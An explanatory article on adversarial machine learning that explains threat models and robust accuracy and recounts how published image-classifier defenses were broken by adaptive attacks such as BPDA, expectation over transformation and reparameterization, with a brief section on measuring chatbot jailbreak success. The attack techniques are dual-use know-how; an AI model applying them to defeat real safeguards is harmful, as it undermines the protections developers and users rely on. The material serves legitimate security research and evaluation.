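# How broken defenses in adversarial machine learning led to narrower robustness claims

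## What is a threat model, and what does it mean to narrow one?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems and of defenses against them. The best-known attacks alter only the input to a trained model, for example by slightly shifting the pixel values in a photograph, or by wording a request so that a chatbot produces content its developer meant it to refuse (a jailbreak). Defenses against such attacks have a poor record. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, notes that the widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that modern cryptography often relies on, so developers mostly adopt defenses because they appear to work. When an attack breaks a defense, the researchers who proposed it or their supporters sometimes retreat to a narrower claim, that it still stops attackers who know less, try less or want something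 else. Judging such a claim requires knowing exactly which attackers it covers. The threat model specifies this by stating the assumptions about what an attacker knows, can do and is trying to achieve, under which the researchers claim that their defense works.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. In one set made for AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the pictures looked unaltered, but the network labelled every one "ostrich". The search mattered far more than the size of the change. When random noise made handwritten digits hard for a person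 to read, a classifier still got about half of them right. Crafted changes with roughly a sixteenth of that spread reduced the accuracy of the classifiers they targeted to zero. A model's tolerance of random noise is therefore poor evidence of how well it tolerates an opponent.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used simple arithmetic to explain why such small changes matter. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have average size m. If an attacker shifts every pixel by a tiny amount ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative, the sum rises by ε × m × n. This can be a large change, because n is about 150,000 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough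 for the same trick to work. The attacker computes the gradient, which shows for each pixel whether raising it would increase or reduce the model's error, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error. With ε at 0.25, on digits whose pixels run from 0 to 1, this single step made one type of network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Stronger attacks take many small steps and pull the image back inside the limit after each one. The standard version is projected gradient descent.

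The limit ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the threat model allows. Its meaning depends on how distance is measured. Under the most common measure, written ℓ∞, ε caps the change to any single pixel value, and a frequent choice is 0.031, or about eight of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Under ℓ2, ε caps the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, so an attacker may change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. Some cap is necessary because, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, an attacker who may move every pixel by half its range can turn any picture plain grey, and then no classifier can do better than guess. They also acknowledge that real attackers seldom respect such caps. But a cap makes a robustness claim precise enough to be proved false, and they argue that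 without a threat model, such a claim is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker still has to find a change within the budget that works, and how hard that is depends on what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has full access to the model and the defense, including the weights, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and read outputs. A grey-box attacker has any level of access between these two.

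Researchers use all three words loosely. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, declined to define them again and instead listed what a defender might reveal or withhold: the architecture and weights, the training algorithm and data, the randomness that some defenses add at test time, and whether the attacker may query the model and gets back full scores or only the top label. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, ordered such items by whether an attacker could compute one from another. An attacker who sees the full scores can work out the top label, and so is at least as well informed as one who sees only labels. Other pairs cannot be ordered this way, such as knowing the architecture without being able to query the model and being able to query it without knowing the architecture. In the attacks that Fenaux and Kerschbaum surveyed,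 information about the training data or the training process could also make up for most of what an attacker lost by having no access to the model, so withholding the model may protect a defender less than one would expect.

What an attacker knows about the model is separate from what they know about the defense. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested detectors of adversarial examples against an attacker who knows everything about the detector, one who knows how the defenders trained it but not its parameters, and an "oblivious" attacker who does not know it exists.

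The adaptive attack is at the opposite end. It is designed after the defense is complete, with knowledge of how the defense works, and is restricted only by the threat model. Researchers insist on adaptive attacks because existing attacks were developed against earlier defenses, so their failure against a new one may show only that they do not suit it. Some defenses, for example, leave the attacker with missing or misleading gradients (obfuscated gradients), which stops gradient-based attacks even though adversarial examples still exist. An attack adapted to one defense also cannot be reused for the next. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defenses, nearly all of which had survived adaptive attacks in the papers that proposed them, and found that no single strategy would have broken them all.

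### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Let f be the model and x an image with true label y. An attack a is a procedure that turns x into an altered image a(x), and A is a set of attacks. Then

R(A) = E[ min over a in A of 1{f(a(x)) = y} ]

The expression 1{f(a(x)) = y} equals 1 if the model labels the altered image correctly and 0 otherwise. Because of the minimum over A, an image counts as safe only if the model labels it correctly under every attack in the set. E is the average over images.

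Choosing the worst attack for each image and then averaging over images can give a lower accuracy than averaging first and then choosing the worst attack. In an invented example, a model classifies 100 images correctly without an attack. Attack 1 fools it on images 1 to 20, attack 2 on images 11 to 50, and attack 3, which needs the model's weights, on images 41 to 95. Accuracy is 80% under attack 1, 60% under attack 2 and 45% under attack 3, and a careless evaluator would report the lowest figure, 45%. But an attacker who has all three can use whichever works on each image, so the model classifies only images 96 to 100 correctly. Robust accuracy is therefore 80% against attack 1 alone, 50% against attacks 1 and 2, and 5% against all three.

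Let A' be a subset of A. For each image, the minimum over fewer attacks can only stay the same or go up, so R(A') is at least R(A). Replacing a claim about A with a claim of the same percentage about A' narrows it, and a narrowed claim is never harder to satisfy. If the attack that refuted the original claim is outside A', it doesn't refute the new one. Suppose the original claim was 70% against all attackers. Attack 3 refutes that claim, but because it needs the weights, it doesn't show whether the defense achieves 70% against attackers without them.

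The narrower claim can still be false. Attackers without the weights can use attacks 1 and 2, which leave the invented model with at most 50% accuracy, so a claim of 70% fails against them too. The 70% figure would hold only if the threat model were narrowed further, to attack 1 alone. Narrowing could continue until the only "attack" left was one that doesn't change the image. Robust accuracy would then equal ordinary accuracy, which is 100% in this example.

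The same inequality applies to testing. An evaluator can try only some of the attacks that a threat model allows, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. (A mathematical proof can supply a lower bound, though Carlini and colleagues note that the usual proofs hold only for the particular images examined.) Croce and Hein (2020) showed how loose the upper bound can be in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They combined four attacks into one automatic test, counted a model as failing on an image if any of the four succeeded, and ran the test on more than 50 published models. Robust accuracy came out below the published figure in all but two cases, and by more than ten percentage points for 13 models, although the attacks were not tailored to the defenses. A weak test and a narrow threat model both inflate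 robust accuracy by leaving out attacks. Researchers who say after a break that they only ever meant the attacks they had tried are redefining their weak test as a narrow threat model.

For language models there is usually no single correct answer to preserve, so researchers instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of attack targets on which the attacker gets the unwanted behaviour. In the example above, it would be 95% for an attacker with all three attacks. With text, someone also has to decide what counts as success. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe a threat model for jailbreaks as a combination of success criteria, a distribution of harmful requests from which the attacker's goals come, and the conditions under which the attacker works. A human or automatic judge applies the criteria, often imperfectly. They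 argue that success rates based on different threat models are not comparable, just as a two-year survival rate under one treatment is not comparable with a three-year rate under another.

A robustness figure can depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. Imagine two chatbots that each give in on 10% of single attempts. The first always gives in on the same ten requests out of a hundred and never on the rest, while the second has a 10% chance of giving in on every request. After fifty independent attempts per request, the first chatbot has still given in on only 10% of requests, but the second has given in on more than 99%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect in practice. When they varied the randomness of a model's output, the average success rate of single attempts hardly changed except at the highest settings, but the chances of success on individual requests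 spread out considerably.

### What authors can narrow

A claim has as many places to shrink as its threat model has parts.

| Limit on | Broader claim covers | Narrower claim covers |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | attackers who have the weights | attackers who can only send queries |
| Computing budget | any number of gradient steps | at most 100 steps |
| Allowed change | eight brightness levels per pixel value | four levels |
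| Number of attempts | unlimited tries per request | one try |
| Goal | any wrong label | one wrong label that the attacker picks beforehand |
| Domain | every request that the developer forbids | requests about one kind of weapon |

A smaller budget removes dangerous inputs from the claim. Limiting the attacker's knowledge or computing power leaves such inputs within the budget and takes away only the means of finding them. An attacker who obtains the weights, or who copies an input that somebody else has found, can still use them. Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on computing power outright. They argue that if an attack takes ten seconds on one model and one second on another, the first model is no more robust.

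Some changes to a threat model look like narrowing but are not. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defense claimed to be robust to ℓ2 changes of at most 1.5, and an attack that instead changes each pixel value by less than 0.1. In a 32 by 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, changing every value by nearly 0.1 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 5.5, far outside the first limit. A large change to one pixel can satisfy the first limit and break the second. Neither set of attacks contains the other, so switching from one measure to the other produces a different claim. The new claim may be easier or harder than the old one, and the inequality above can't be used to determine which.

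### After a break

When an attack succeeds, authors can narrow their claim, but they can also concede, dispute the attack, or modify the defense. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all thirteen defenses before submitting their paper, and in every case but one, where they got no reply, the developers acknowledged that the attacks worked. Authors who dispute an attack can argue that it contains an error or that it went outside the threat model. Carlini and colleagues accept the second objection where it is true. In the ℓ2 case just described, the attack is useful research and may show that the defense has little practical value, but it is not a break, because nobody had claimed robustness to such changes. Authors who modify the defense can keep their original claim. The earlier result then no longer settles whether the claim holds, and neither does the failure of the same attack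 against the new version. Athalye and colleagues hold that the modified defense needs a new adaptive attack designed with knowledge of the modification.

The objection that an attack went outside the threat model is stronger if the authors stated the limit before the attack. If they claimed in advance 70% against attackers without the weights, each later query attack that failed is evidence for the claim, because it could have shown the claim to be false. If they instead added the limit after learning that attack 3 needs the weights, the new claim is consistent with attack 3, but this is little evidence for it because they already knew about the attack when they set the limit. Earlier failed attacks that didn't use the weights are also weak evidence, because nobody had much reason to build the best possible attack without the weights while they were available.

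The later limit can still be valid, and it may even describe the situation that matters, such as a model that a company offers only through a query interface while guarding its weights. But the timing affects how well the existing record supports the claim, which still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack designed to be as strong as the new limit allows. A limit stated in advance needs the same test. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses whose authors had claimed white-box robustness from the start, and they broke six completely and one partially within the threat models those authors had chosen.

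## Why did most of the 2018 defenses fail when attackers adapted to them?

All nine defenses came from ICLR 2018, one of the main annual conferences on machine learning. Athalye and colleagues took the accepted papers that argued for white-box robustness by experiment, rather than picking defenses that looked weak. They left out two papers that offered mathematical proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. They also included local intrinsic dimensionality, a method of detecting adversarial examples that was not intended as a defense. The results therefore show how well one conference's peer-reviewed claims of white-box robustness held up under attack.

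Each attack used the distance measure and stayed within the perturbation limit set in the defense's paper. If the defense made random choices, the white-box attacker knew their probabilities but not which choice would come next.

The tests used three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). On MNIST and CIFAR-10, an attack succeeded if it caused any wrong label. On ImageNet, it had to produce a specific wrong label, chosen at random, because getting a classifier to mistake one breed of dog for another would prove little.

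| Defense | Method | Dataset | Budget | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | rewrites each pixel value as a row of 0s and 1s | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | flags images with unusual distances to their neighbours | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 5% |
| Input transformations | crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | ImageNet | 0.005 (ℓ2) | 0% |
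| Stochastic activation pruning | switches off neurons at random | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | changes the image's size and position at random | ImageNet | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| PixelDefend | moves the image to a more probable one nearby | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | replaces the image with a similar one from an image generator | MNIST | 0.005 (ℓ2) | 55% |
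| Adversarial training | trains the model on adversarial examples | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | adds adversarial examples made for an earlier model | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (ℓ∞) | 15% |

The ℓ2 budgets in the table are normalized by the number of pixels, so they look much smaller than ordinary ℓ2 distances. The papers on thermometer encoding, input transformations and PixelDefend also proposed combining their methods with adversarial training, but the table shows each method alone.

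Seven of the nine defenses, all but the two forms of adversarial training, relied on obfuscated gradients. Their developers had mostly tested them with gradient-based attacks and mistook the attacks' failure for robustness. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy reported for either form of adversarial training. For cascade adversarial training, that accuracy was only 16%, which its developers had measured with a strong attack. Ordinary adversarial training achieved over 70% at the same perturbation budget.

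### Shattered gradients

At each step, a gradient attack makes a forward pass through the network, which turns the image into a score for each class. A backward pass then starts from the error and multiplies the slopes of successive layers to find how each pixel affected it, so a single layer without a usable slope can ruin the calculation.

One of the input transformations rounds pixel values to reduce the number of brightness levels in an image. If the remaining levels are 0.1 apart, values of 0.43 and 0.44 both become 0.4, so the slope there is zero. At 0.45 the output jumps to the next level, and the slope is undefined. Athalye and colleagues call gradients shattered if they are missing or incorrect for reasons like this, or because of numerical errors.

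Their answer was Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. Let f be the original classifier and g the processing step that the defense puts in front of it, so that the defended classifier is f(g(x)). Defenders usually design g to leave the image looking much the same. Since g(x) ≈ x, the attacker can treat its slope as 1:

∇f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇f(x) at x = g(x̂)

The attacker processes the current image x̂ as the defense would, computes the original classifier's gradient at the result, and uses that gradient to change x̂. This treats the rounding step as if it had a slope of 1. That slope is wrong for a step from 0.43 to 0.44, because both values round to 0.4, but it is about right over a longer distance, because raising the pixel from 0.43 to 0.53 raises the output from 0.4 to 0.5. Many small steps in a roughly correct direction eventually move enough pixels across the rounding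 boundaries.

The general version of BPDA works for a troublesome layer anywhere in the network. The attacker finds a smooth function that behaves similarly and substitutes it on the backward pass only, so the forward pass must still use the real layer. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute on both passes, the attack was completely ineffective against PixelDefend and many times less effective against thermometer encoding, because they were optimizing against a different model from the one they had to fool. BPDA tends to need more steps than an ordinary gradient attack because its gradients are approximate.

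### Random gradients

Some defenses add randomness when they classify an image. The gradient then depends on which random choice the defense happened to make, and a change that works for one choice may fail for the next. The technique for this case, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), came from earlier work by Athalye and others. If the defense applies a random transformation t, drawn from a distribution T, the attacker optimizes the average result over T:

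∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) × (∇f(t₁(x)) + … + ∇f(tₖ(x)))

Here t₁ to tₖ are k random draws, and the attacker makes new ones at every step. The equality holds because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients.

Random resizing and padding shows why attackers need to sample a defense's random choices. The defense enlarges a 299 by 299 image to a random size of up to 330 by 330, then places it at a random position in a 331 by 331 frame, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. Its authors tried an attack on a small fixed set of combinations, which left accuracy at 32.8% on images that the model had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack on a much larger set as "computationally impossible". But an attacker can sample combinations instead of trying them all. Athalye and colleagues found that the original attack had overfitted to its fixed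 set. With EOT they reduced accuracy to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the model ten times out of ten.

The authors of stochastic activation pruning had tested it only with attacks that took a single step, using the gradient from one random draw. An average of ten draws per step was enough to bring accuracy down to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. (The attackers also had to fix a numerical problem, since the defense led to division by numbers very close to zero.)

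The strongest input transformations combined randomness with operations that have no usable gradient. One, image quilting, rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean pictures. The defense's authors reported over 60% accuracy for their best versions and thought it particularly important that an attacker could not know the random choices. EOT and BPDA together reduced accuracy to 0%. The defense's authors replied that it might be stronger against an attacker who lacked complete information about the quilting.

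### Gradients that vanish or explode

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both run a long calculation to clean up an image before classifying it. To differentiate through this calculation, the attacker has to multiply the slopes of all its steps, and the product can be too small or too large to be much use for deciding how to change a pixel. If each of 100 steps has a slope of 0.5, the product is less than 10⁻³⁰, and if each has a slope of 1.5, it is more than 10¹⁷.

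Reparameterization avoids the long calculation by searching only among images that it would leave alone. Suppose that g is the clean-up step, and that the attacker can find a smooth function h with g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. If the attacker writes the image as x = h(z), the defended classifier simplifies:

f(g(x)) = f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))

The attacker can now search over z and never has to differentiate through g.

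Defense-GAN comes with a natural choice for h. It contains a generator G, a network that turns a list of numbers z into a picture resembling the training data. To classify an image, the defense looks for the z whose picture is closest to it, then classifies that picture. Athalye and colleagues therefore searched for a z that made G(z) both close to the original image and likely to get a wrong label, by minimizing

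‖G(z) − x‖² + c × ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is low when the attack succeeds and c sets its importance relative to closeness. They found adversarial examples for every image, with an average change of 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for a classifier with no defense.

This attack would defeat a perfect version of Defense-GAN, but it failed against the real one. The real defense uses gradient descent to search for the closest picture the generator can make, and it doesn't always find it, so it changed the adversarial pictures even though the generator had produced them. The attackers used BPDA instead, which succeeded on 45% of images. Defense-GAN is the only defense in the study that was partially broken, and its remaining accuracy came from this inexact search. The result disproves the idea behind the defense, but it is a less clear measure of how robust the actual program is.

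BPDA also defeated PixelDefend. PixelDefend had claimed 46% accuracy for an ordinary classifier behind the defense, and had ruled out an attack on the whole system because the gradients would vanish and take too much computation. BPDA needed no gradient through the clean-up calculation, and it reduced accuracy to 9%.

### Thermometer encoding, from claim to break

In *Thermometer Encoding* (2018), Buckman, Roy and colleagues tried to remove the near-linearity that Goodfellow, a co-author, had earlier blamed for adversarial examples.

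Their method replaces each pixel value with a row of binary digits. With l levels, digit k is 1 if the pixel value is greater than k/l, and 0 otherwise. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000 because it is greater than 0.1 through 0.6 but not 0.7. The network can give each digit its own weight, so its response to increasing brightness no longer has to follow a straight line.

The encoding also shatters the gradient. Every pixel value from 0.61 to 0.69 produces the same row of digits, so a small change usually has no effect. Buckman and colleagues knew that ordinary gradient descent would not work, so they designed their own attack on the encoded digits. They used it to test the model and to train it on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031, accuracy under this attack was 50% with the encoding alone and about 80% with the encoding and adversarial training. Their abstract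 reports an increase in the best accuracy from 50.00% to 79.16% under the "strongest known white-box attack".

Another result in their own evaluation should have ruled out this figure as a measure of white-box robustness. They had also made adversarial examples on a separate model with ordinary adversarial training and tried them on the encoded model. This transfer attack reduced accuracy to 67% without using the encoded model's weights or gradients. An attacker with the weights can run the same attack, so robust accuracy against white-box attackers couldn't be higher than 67%. The white-box attack that left accuracy at 80% must therefore have missed many adversarial examples within the budget. If it missed them because the gradients were misleading, it might have missed others too, and robust accuracy could be lower than 67%.

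For their adaptive attack, Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding on the forward pass and replaced it on the backward pass with

τ̂ₖ(x) = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

For a pixel value of 0.66 and ten levels, this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and then four zeros. Rounding each number up to a whole number recovers 1111110000. The published formula rounds down, apparently by mistake, since that would turn every digit into 0. The unrounded version has a slope of 1 for the first six digits, so the attacker can again calculate how a change to the pixel affects the model's error.

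Without adversarial training, the encoded model's accuracy fell to 1% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031, no better than a standard model. With adversarial training, Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% accuracy against the original attack, but their own attack reduced it to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%, so adding the encoding lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points, though it had appeared to raise it by almost 30. They attribute the loss to training against an attack that was too weak to prepare the model for stronger ones.

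### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five kinds of result that suggest a defense is masking its gradients, and the 67% result is an example of one of them.

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| Attacks that take one step beat attacks that take many | more steps should find stronger changes within the same budget |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks | a white-box attacker can use any black-box attack |
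| Attacks with no limit on the change fall short of 100% success | such an attacker can replace the image entirely |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none | a search guided by gradients should beat guessing |
| A larger budget doesn't increase success | it includes every change that the smaller budget allows |

In each case, an attacker with more information, more steps or more freedom does no better than one with less, which suggests that the attack fails to use these advantages. Defense-GAN reported such a result. With no limit on how much an image could be changed, its white-box attack caused errors on only 30% of images for the most vulnerable model and on fewer than 5% for the strongest. Against the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, an adaptive attack with no limit had a 0% success rate. Athalye and colleagues then fooled that detector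 without targeting it, by making adversarial examples that the classifier labelled wrongly with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of them as ordinary images, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

Researchers can also misread the signs of gradient masking. One defense that Tramèr and colleagues examined in 2020 combined many classifiers using an error-correcting code. The paper proposing it reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, and cited the falling accuracy curve as evidence that the defense did not mask gradients. But a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every picture plain grey, so accuracy should have dropped to the level of guessing. It stayed higher because a sequence of exponentials and logarithms in the code made the gradients numerically unstable. After Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary operations and strengthened the attack, accuracy at a budget of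 0.031 fell from the reported 57% to under 5%.

The presence of a warning sign is good reason to distrust an evaluation, but the absence of all five is much weaker evidence that the evaluation is sound. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that the list might not cover every case, but researchers began to use it as a test that a defense could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, demonstrated the problem using Parametric Noise Injection, a defense that adds random noise inside a network and learns during training how much to add. The paper that proposed the defense reported that it showed none of the five signs.

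Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise and attacked them on ImageNet. For one network with a budget of 4/255, accuracy under an ordinary ten-step attack was 50.94% without the noise and 60.60% with it. When the attacker used EOT, averaging 25 gradients at each step, accuracy with the noise fell to 44.50%. In all 16 combinations of network, budget and type of noise they tested, the noise raised accuracy against the ordinary ten-step attack but lowered it when that attack used EOT.

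Popovic and colleagues took the checklist result from the original paper and did not repeat the five checks on their own models, so the counterexample is imperfect. But a noisy gradient could still pass the checks. If it points in a roughly useful direction, many steps will do better than one and a larger budget will help, as the checks expect, while the attack still misses adversarial examples that an averaged gradient would find. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT attacks to the checklist but acknowledge that even the longer list may miss some cases.

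### Why adaptive attacks by a defense's own authors were too weak

By 2020 most researchers had accepted that they should attack their own defenses. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. For their study, they chose thirteen defenses that illustrated different ideas. All had been accepted at leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) with claims of white-box robustness. In a commentary on the study, *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) counts only three papers that had made no serious attempt at an adaptive attack.

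Unlike the 2018 attacks, the attacks that broke the thirteen defenses needed no new techniques, and they were consistently simpler than those the defenses' creators had tried. The following examples show accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Defense | Problem with the original attack | Budget (ℓ∞) | Reported accuracy | Accuracy after a better attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble diversity | stopped after too few steps | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
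| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | relied on gradients that the defense destroys | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Mixup Inference | averaged the results of failed attacks | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | ignored randomness when computing gradients | 8/255 | about 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | pursued the wrong objective | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

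The ensemble-diversity paper is the clearest case of testing a defense with too little effort. It trained several networks to disagree with one another and tested them with many attacks, but three of the main attacks were nearly identical and ran for only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, which lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps and to 10% with 250. Running the attack from three different starting points lowered it to 7%, and repeating a different kind of attack a few times lowered it to 0%.

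More often, a paper reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it properly to the new one. ME-Net randomly discards pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. The ME-Net paper used BPDA, but at each step it calculated the gradient for only one random selection of pixels. Averaging the gradient over 40 selections reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained version from about 50% to 32%. The same type of network keeps more than 40% accuracy under attack with adversarial training alone, so ME-Net, like thermometer encoding, made adversarial training less effective.

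An attack can also fail because it applies a suitable technique to the wrong objective. One detector in the study, from *The Odds are Odd*, adds random noise to an image and measures how much the class scores change. Ordinary images have moderate scores that change little. Many standard attacks produce images whose scores are unusually high, while attacks that look for the smallest possible change produce images whose scores are unusually sensitive to noise. *The Odds are Odd* tested the detector against EOT, which made the images less sensitive to noise but left their scores too high. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered the image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. When they added EOT to this new objective, the detection rate fell from the claimed 71.4% to 0%.

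Tramèr and colleagues initially expected asymmetrical adversarial training to survive their attacks, and thought that its authors had done everything right. The defense has one detector for each class. In one version, a separate classifier predicts a class, and the system accepts the prediction only if that class's detector gives a high enough score. The original attack rewarded a high score from any incorrect detector, even if the classifier had predicted a different class. It could therefore use up the small change it was allowed to make to the input on raising a score that the system didn't check. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one incorrect class at a time and tried to make the classifier predict it and its detector give a high score. This reduced that version's accuracy from 30% to 11%. The defense kept some robustness, and further attempts to strengthen the attack lowered accuracy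 by only about one more percentage point.

In his commentary, Carlini says that the defenses failed in basically the same way as those of 2018, by making gradient descent difficult, even though their authors had argued at length that they did not. The joint paper supports this for k-Winners-Take-All and several others, but describes more varied causes overall. For asymmetrical adversarial training, it finds no sign of masked gradients and attributes the failure to the objective. For ensemble diversity, the attacks mainly needed more and larger steps. In each case, the defense's authors stopped improving their attacks too early.

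This is also why a fixed set of tests can't solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. Croce and Hein's automatic test covered four of the same thirteen defenses, and it only partly succeeded against two that the hand-designed attacks broke completely.

Carlini thinks incentives are part of the explanation. Someone who has spent six months on a defense has little reason to then try to break it, because a broken defense is hard to publish. Each of the three conferences had recently received between fifty and a hundred submissions on defenses, too many for the few reviewers who know how to check their evaluations. He also believes reviewers tend to reject papers that claim robustness only under a restricted threat model, even when the work is good. He offers no figures for this, and it may be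 only his impression. But if he is right, authors had a reason to claim white-box robustness at the start, even if a claim about weaker attackers would have been easier to support.

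## Can a broken defense be saved by assuming the attacker knows less?

A defense that fails against an attacker with complete knowledge of it might still stop one who knows less. Researchers who fall back on this narrower claim are relying on a secret. The claim holds only if the defender can keep the secret and the attacker can neither work it out nor succeed without it. These secrets have ranged from the weights of a few small networks to the existence of the defense itself.

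### Kerckhoffs's principle

The standard objection to relying on secrecy comes from cryptography. In an 1883 article on military ciphers, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains a full description of it. Its users should need to protect only a key, which they can change whenever they like. A key is easier to keep secret than a design because it is short and fewer people need to know it. If it leaks, users can restore security by choosing a new one, whereas a leaked design is hard to replace. Someone who evaluates a cipher by Kerckhoffs's principle therefore assumes that the attacker knows everything except the key.

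The argument is even stronger for most machine learning defenses, because their designers publish them, often with code. An attacker who doesn't know which defense a system uses can try attacks on the published ones in turn.

The principle still lets a defender keep some information secret. Athalye and colleagues accept this, but they think that in a convincing threat model the attacker should at least know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to query the model. The defender could still keep the weights and any random choices secret.

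Whether such a secret works like a key can be put as a calculation. Let d_k be the defense with secret k, which the defender draws at random from a distribution P. An attacker who knows P but not k can look for the altered image x', within the perturbation budget, that works for as many values of k as possible. The attacker's best chance of success with one image is

S = max over x' of Pr[d_k fails on x'], with k drawn from P

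For comparison, the chance of guessing a 128-bit cipher key on the first try is 2⁻¹²⁸. If S is close to 1, a single image defeats the defense under almost any secret, so hiding or changing the secret doesn't help. An attacker can search for such an image by averaging over many draws of k, as in expectation over transformation.

### Hiding the existence of the defense

Two defenses at CVPR 2018, a computer-vision conference, were published with claims about white-box attacks. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) trained a network to clean up images before classification. They judged the cleaning by its effect on the classifier's outputs instead of by how the pixels looked. According to their abstract, it made the classifier "more robust to either white-box or black-box adversarial attacks", and their entry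 won a competition for defenses. In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) randomly replaced some pixels with nearby ones and then smoothed the image. They also wrote that they were considering white-box attacks.

Liao and colleagues assumed a white-box attacker who did not know about the denoiser. They acknowledged in the paper that, under the definitions in Carlini and Wagner's work on detectors, their attacks "should be called oblivious attacks". Athalye and Carlini quoted this sentence when they published their break in April 2018, in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, so Liao and colleagues had stated the limit before the break was published. But someone who read only the abstract would have thought the claim was much broader.

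Athalye and Carlini attacked both defenses on ImageNet with full knowledge of each and a budget of 4/255, smaller than in the original papers. For the denoiser, ordinary projected gradient descent through the denoiser and classifier was enough to reduce accuracy to 0% and make the model give any label they chose. Attacking Pixel Deflection required BPDA because replacing pixels has no usable gradient. Its accuracy also fell to 0%, and the attack produced the chosen label on 97% of images, counting a success only if the label appeared in nine out of ten runs. Athalye and Carlini thank researchers from both groups for discussing the defenses but report no reply to the results.

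Athalye and Carlini object that a claim about oblivious attackers isn't worth making, though these results don't refute it. Carlini and Wagner had introduced the oblivious attacker as an extremely weak opponent, to show that some detectors failed even against it. Many earlier schemes already stopped oblivious attacks, and a serious attacker would consider that a defense might be present. Even in a black-box threat model, Athalye and Carlini argue, the attacker may know that the defense exists and lack only its exact parameters. Kerckhoffs's argument leads to the same conclusion, because once attackers learn that a defense exists, the defender can only switch to a different defense.

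*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), by Guo, Rana and colleagues, is harder to classify. They cite Kerckhoffs against earlier defenses because an attacker could alter the attack to get around them. They also set out to find transformations that would work against an attacker with information about the defense, and they call two of them "very effective defenses in practice". In their grey-box setting, however, the attacker knows the model's weights but "is unaware of the defense strategy that is being used".

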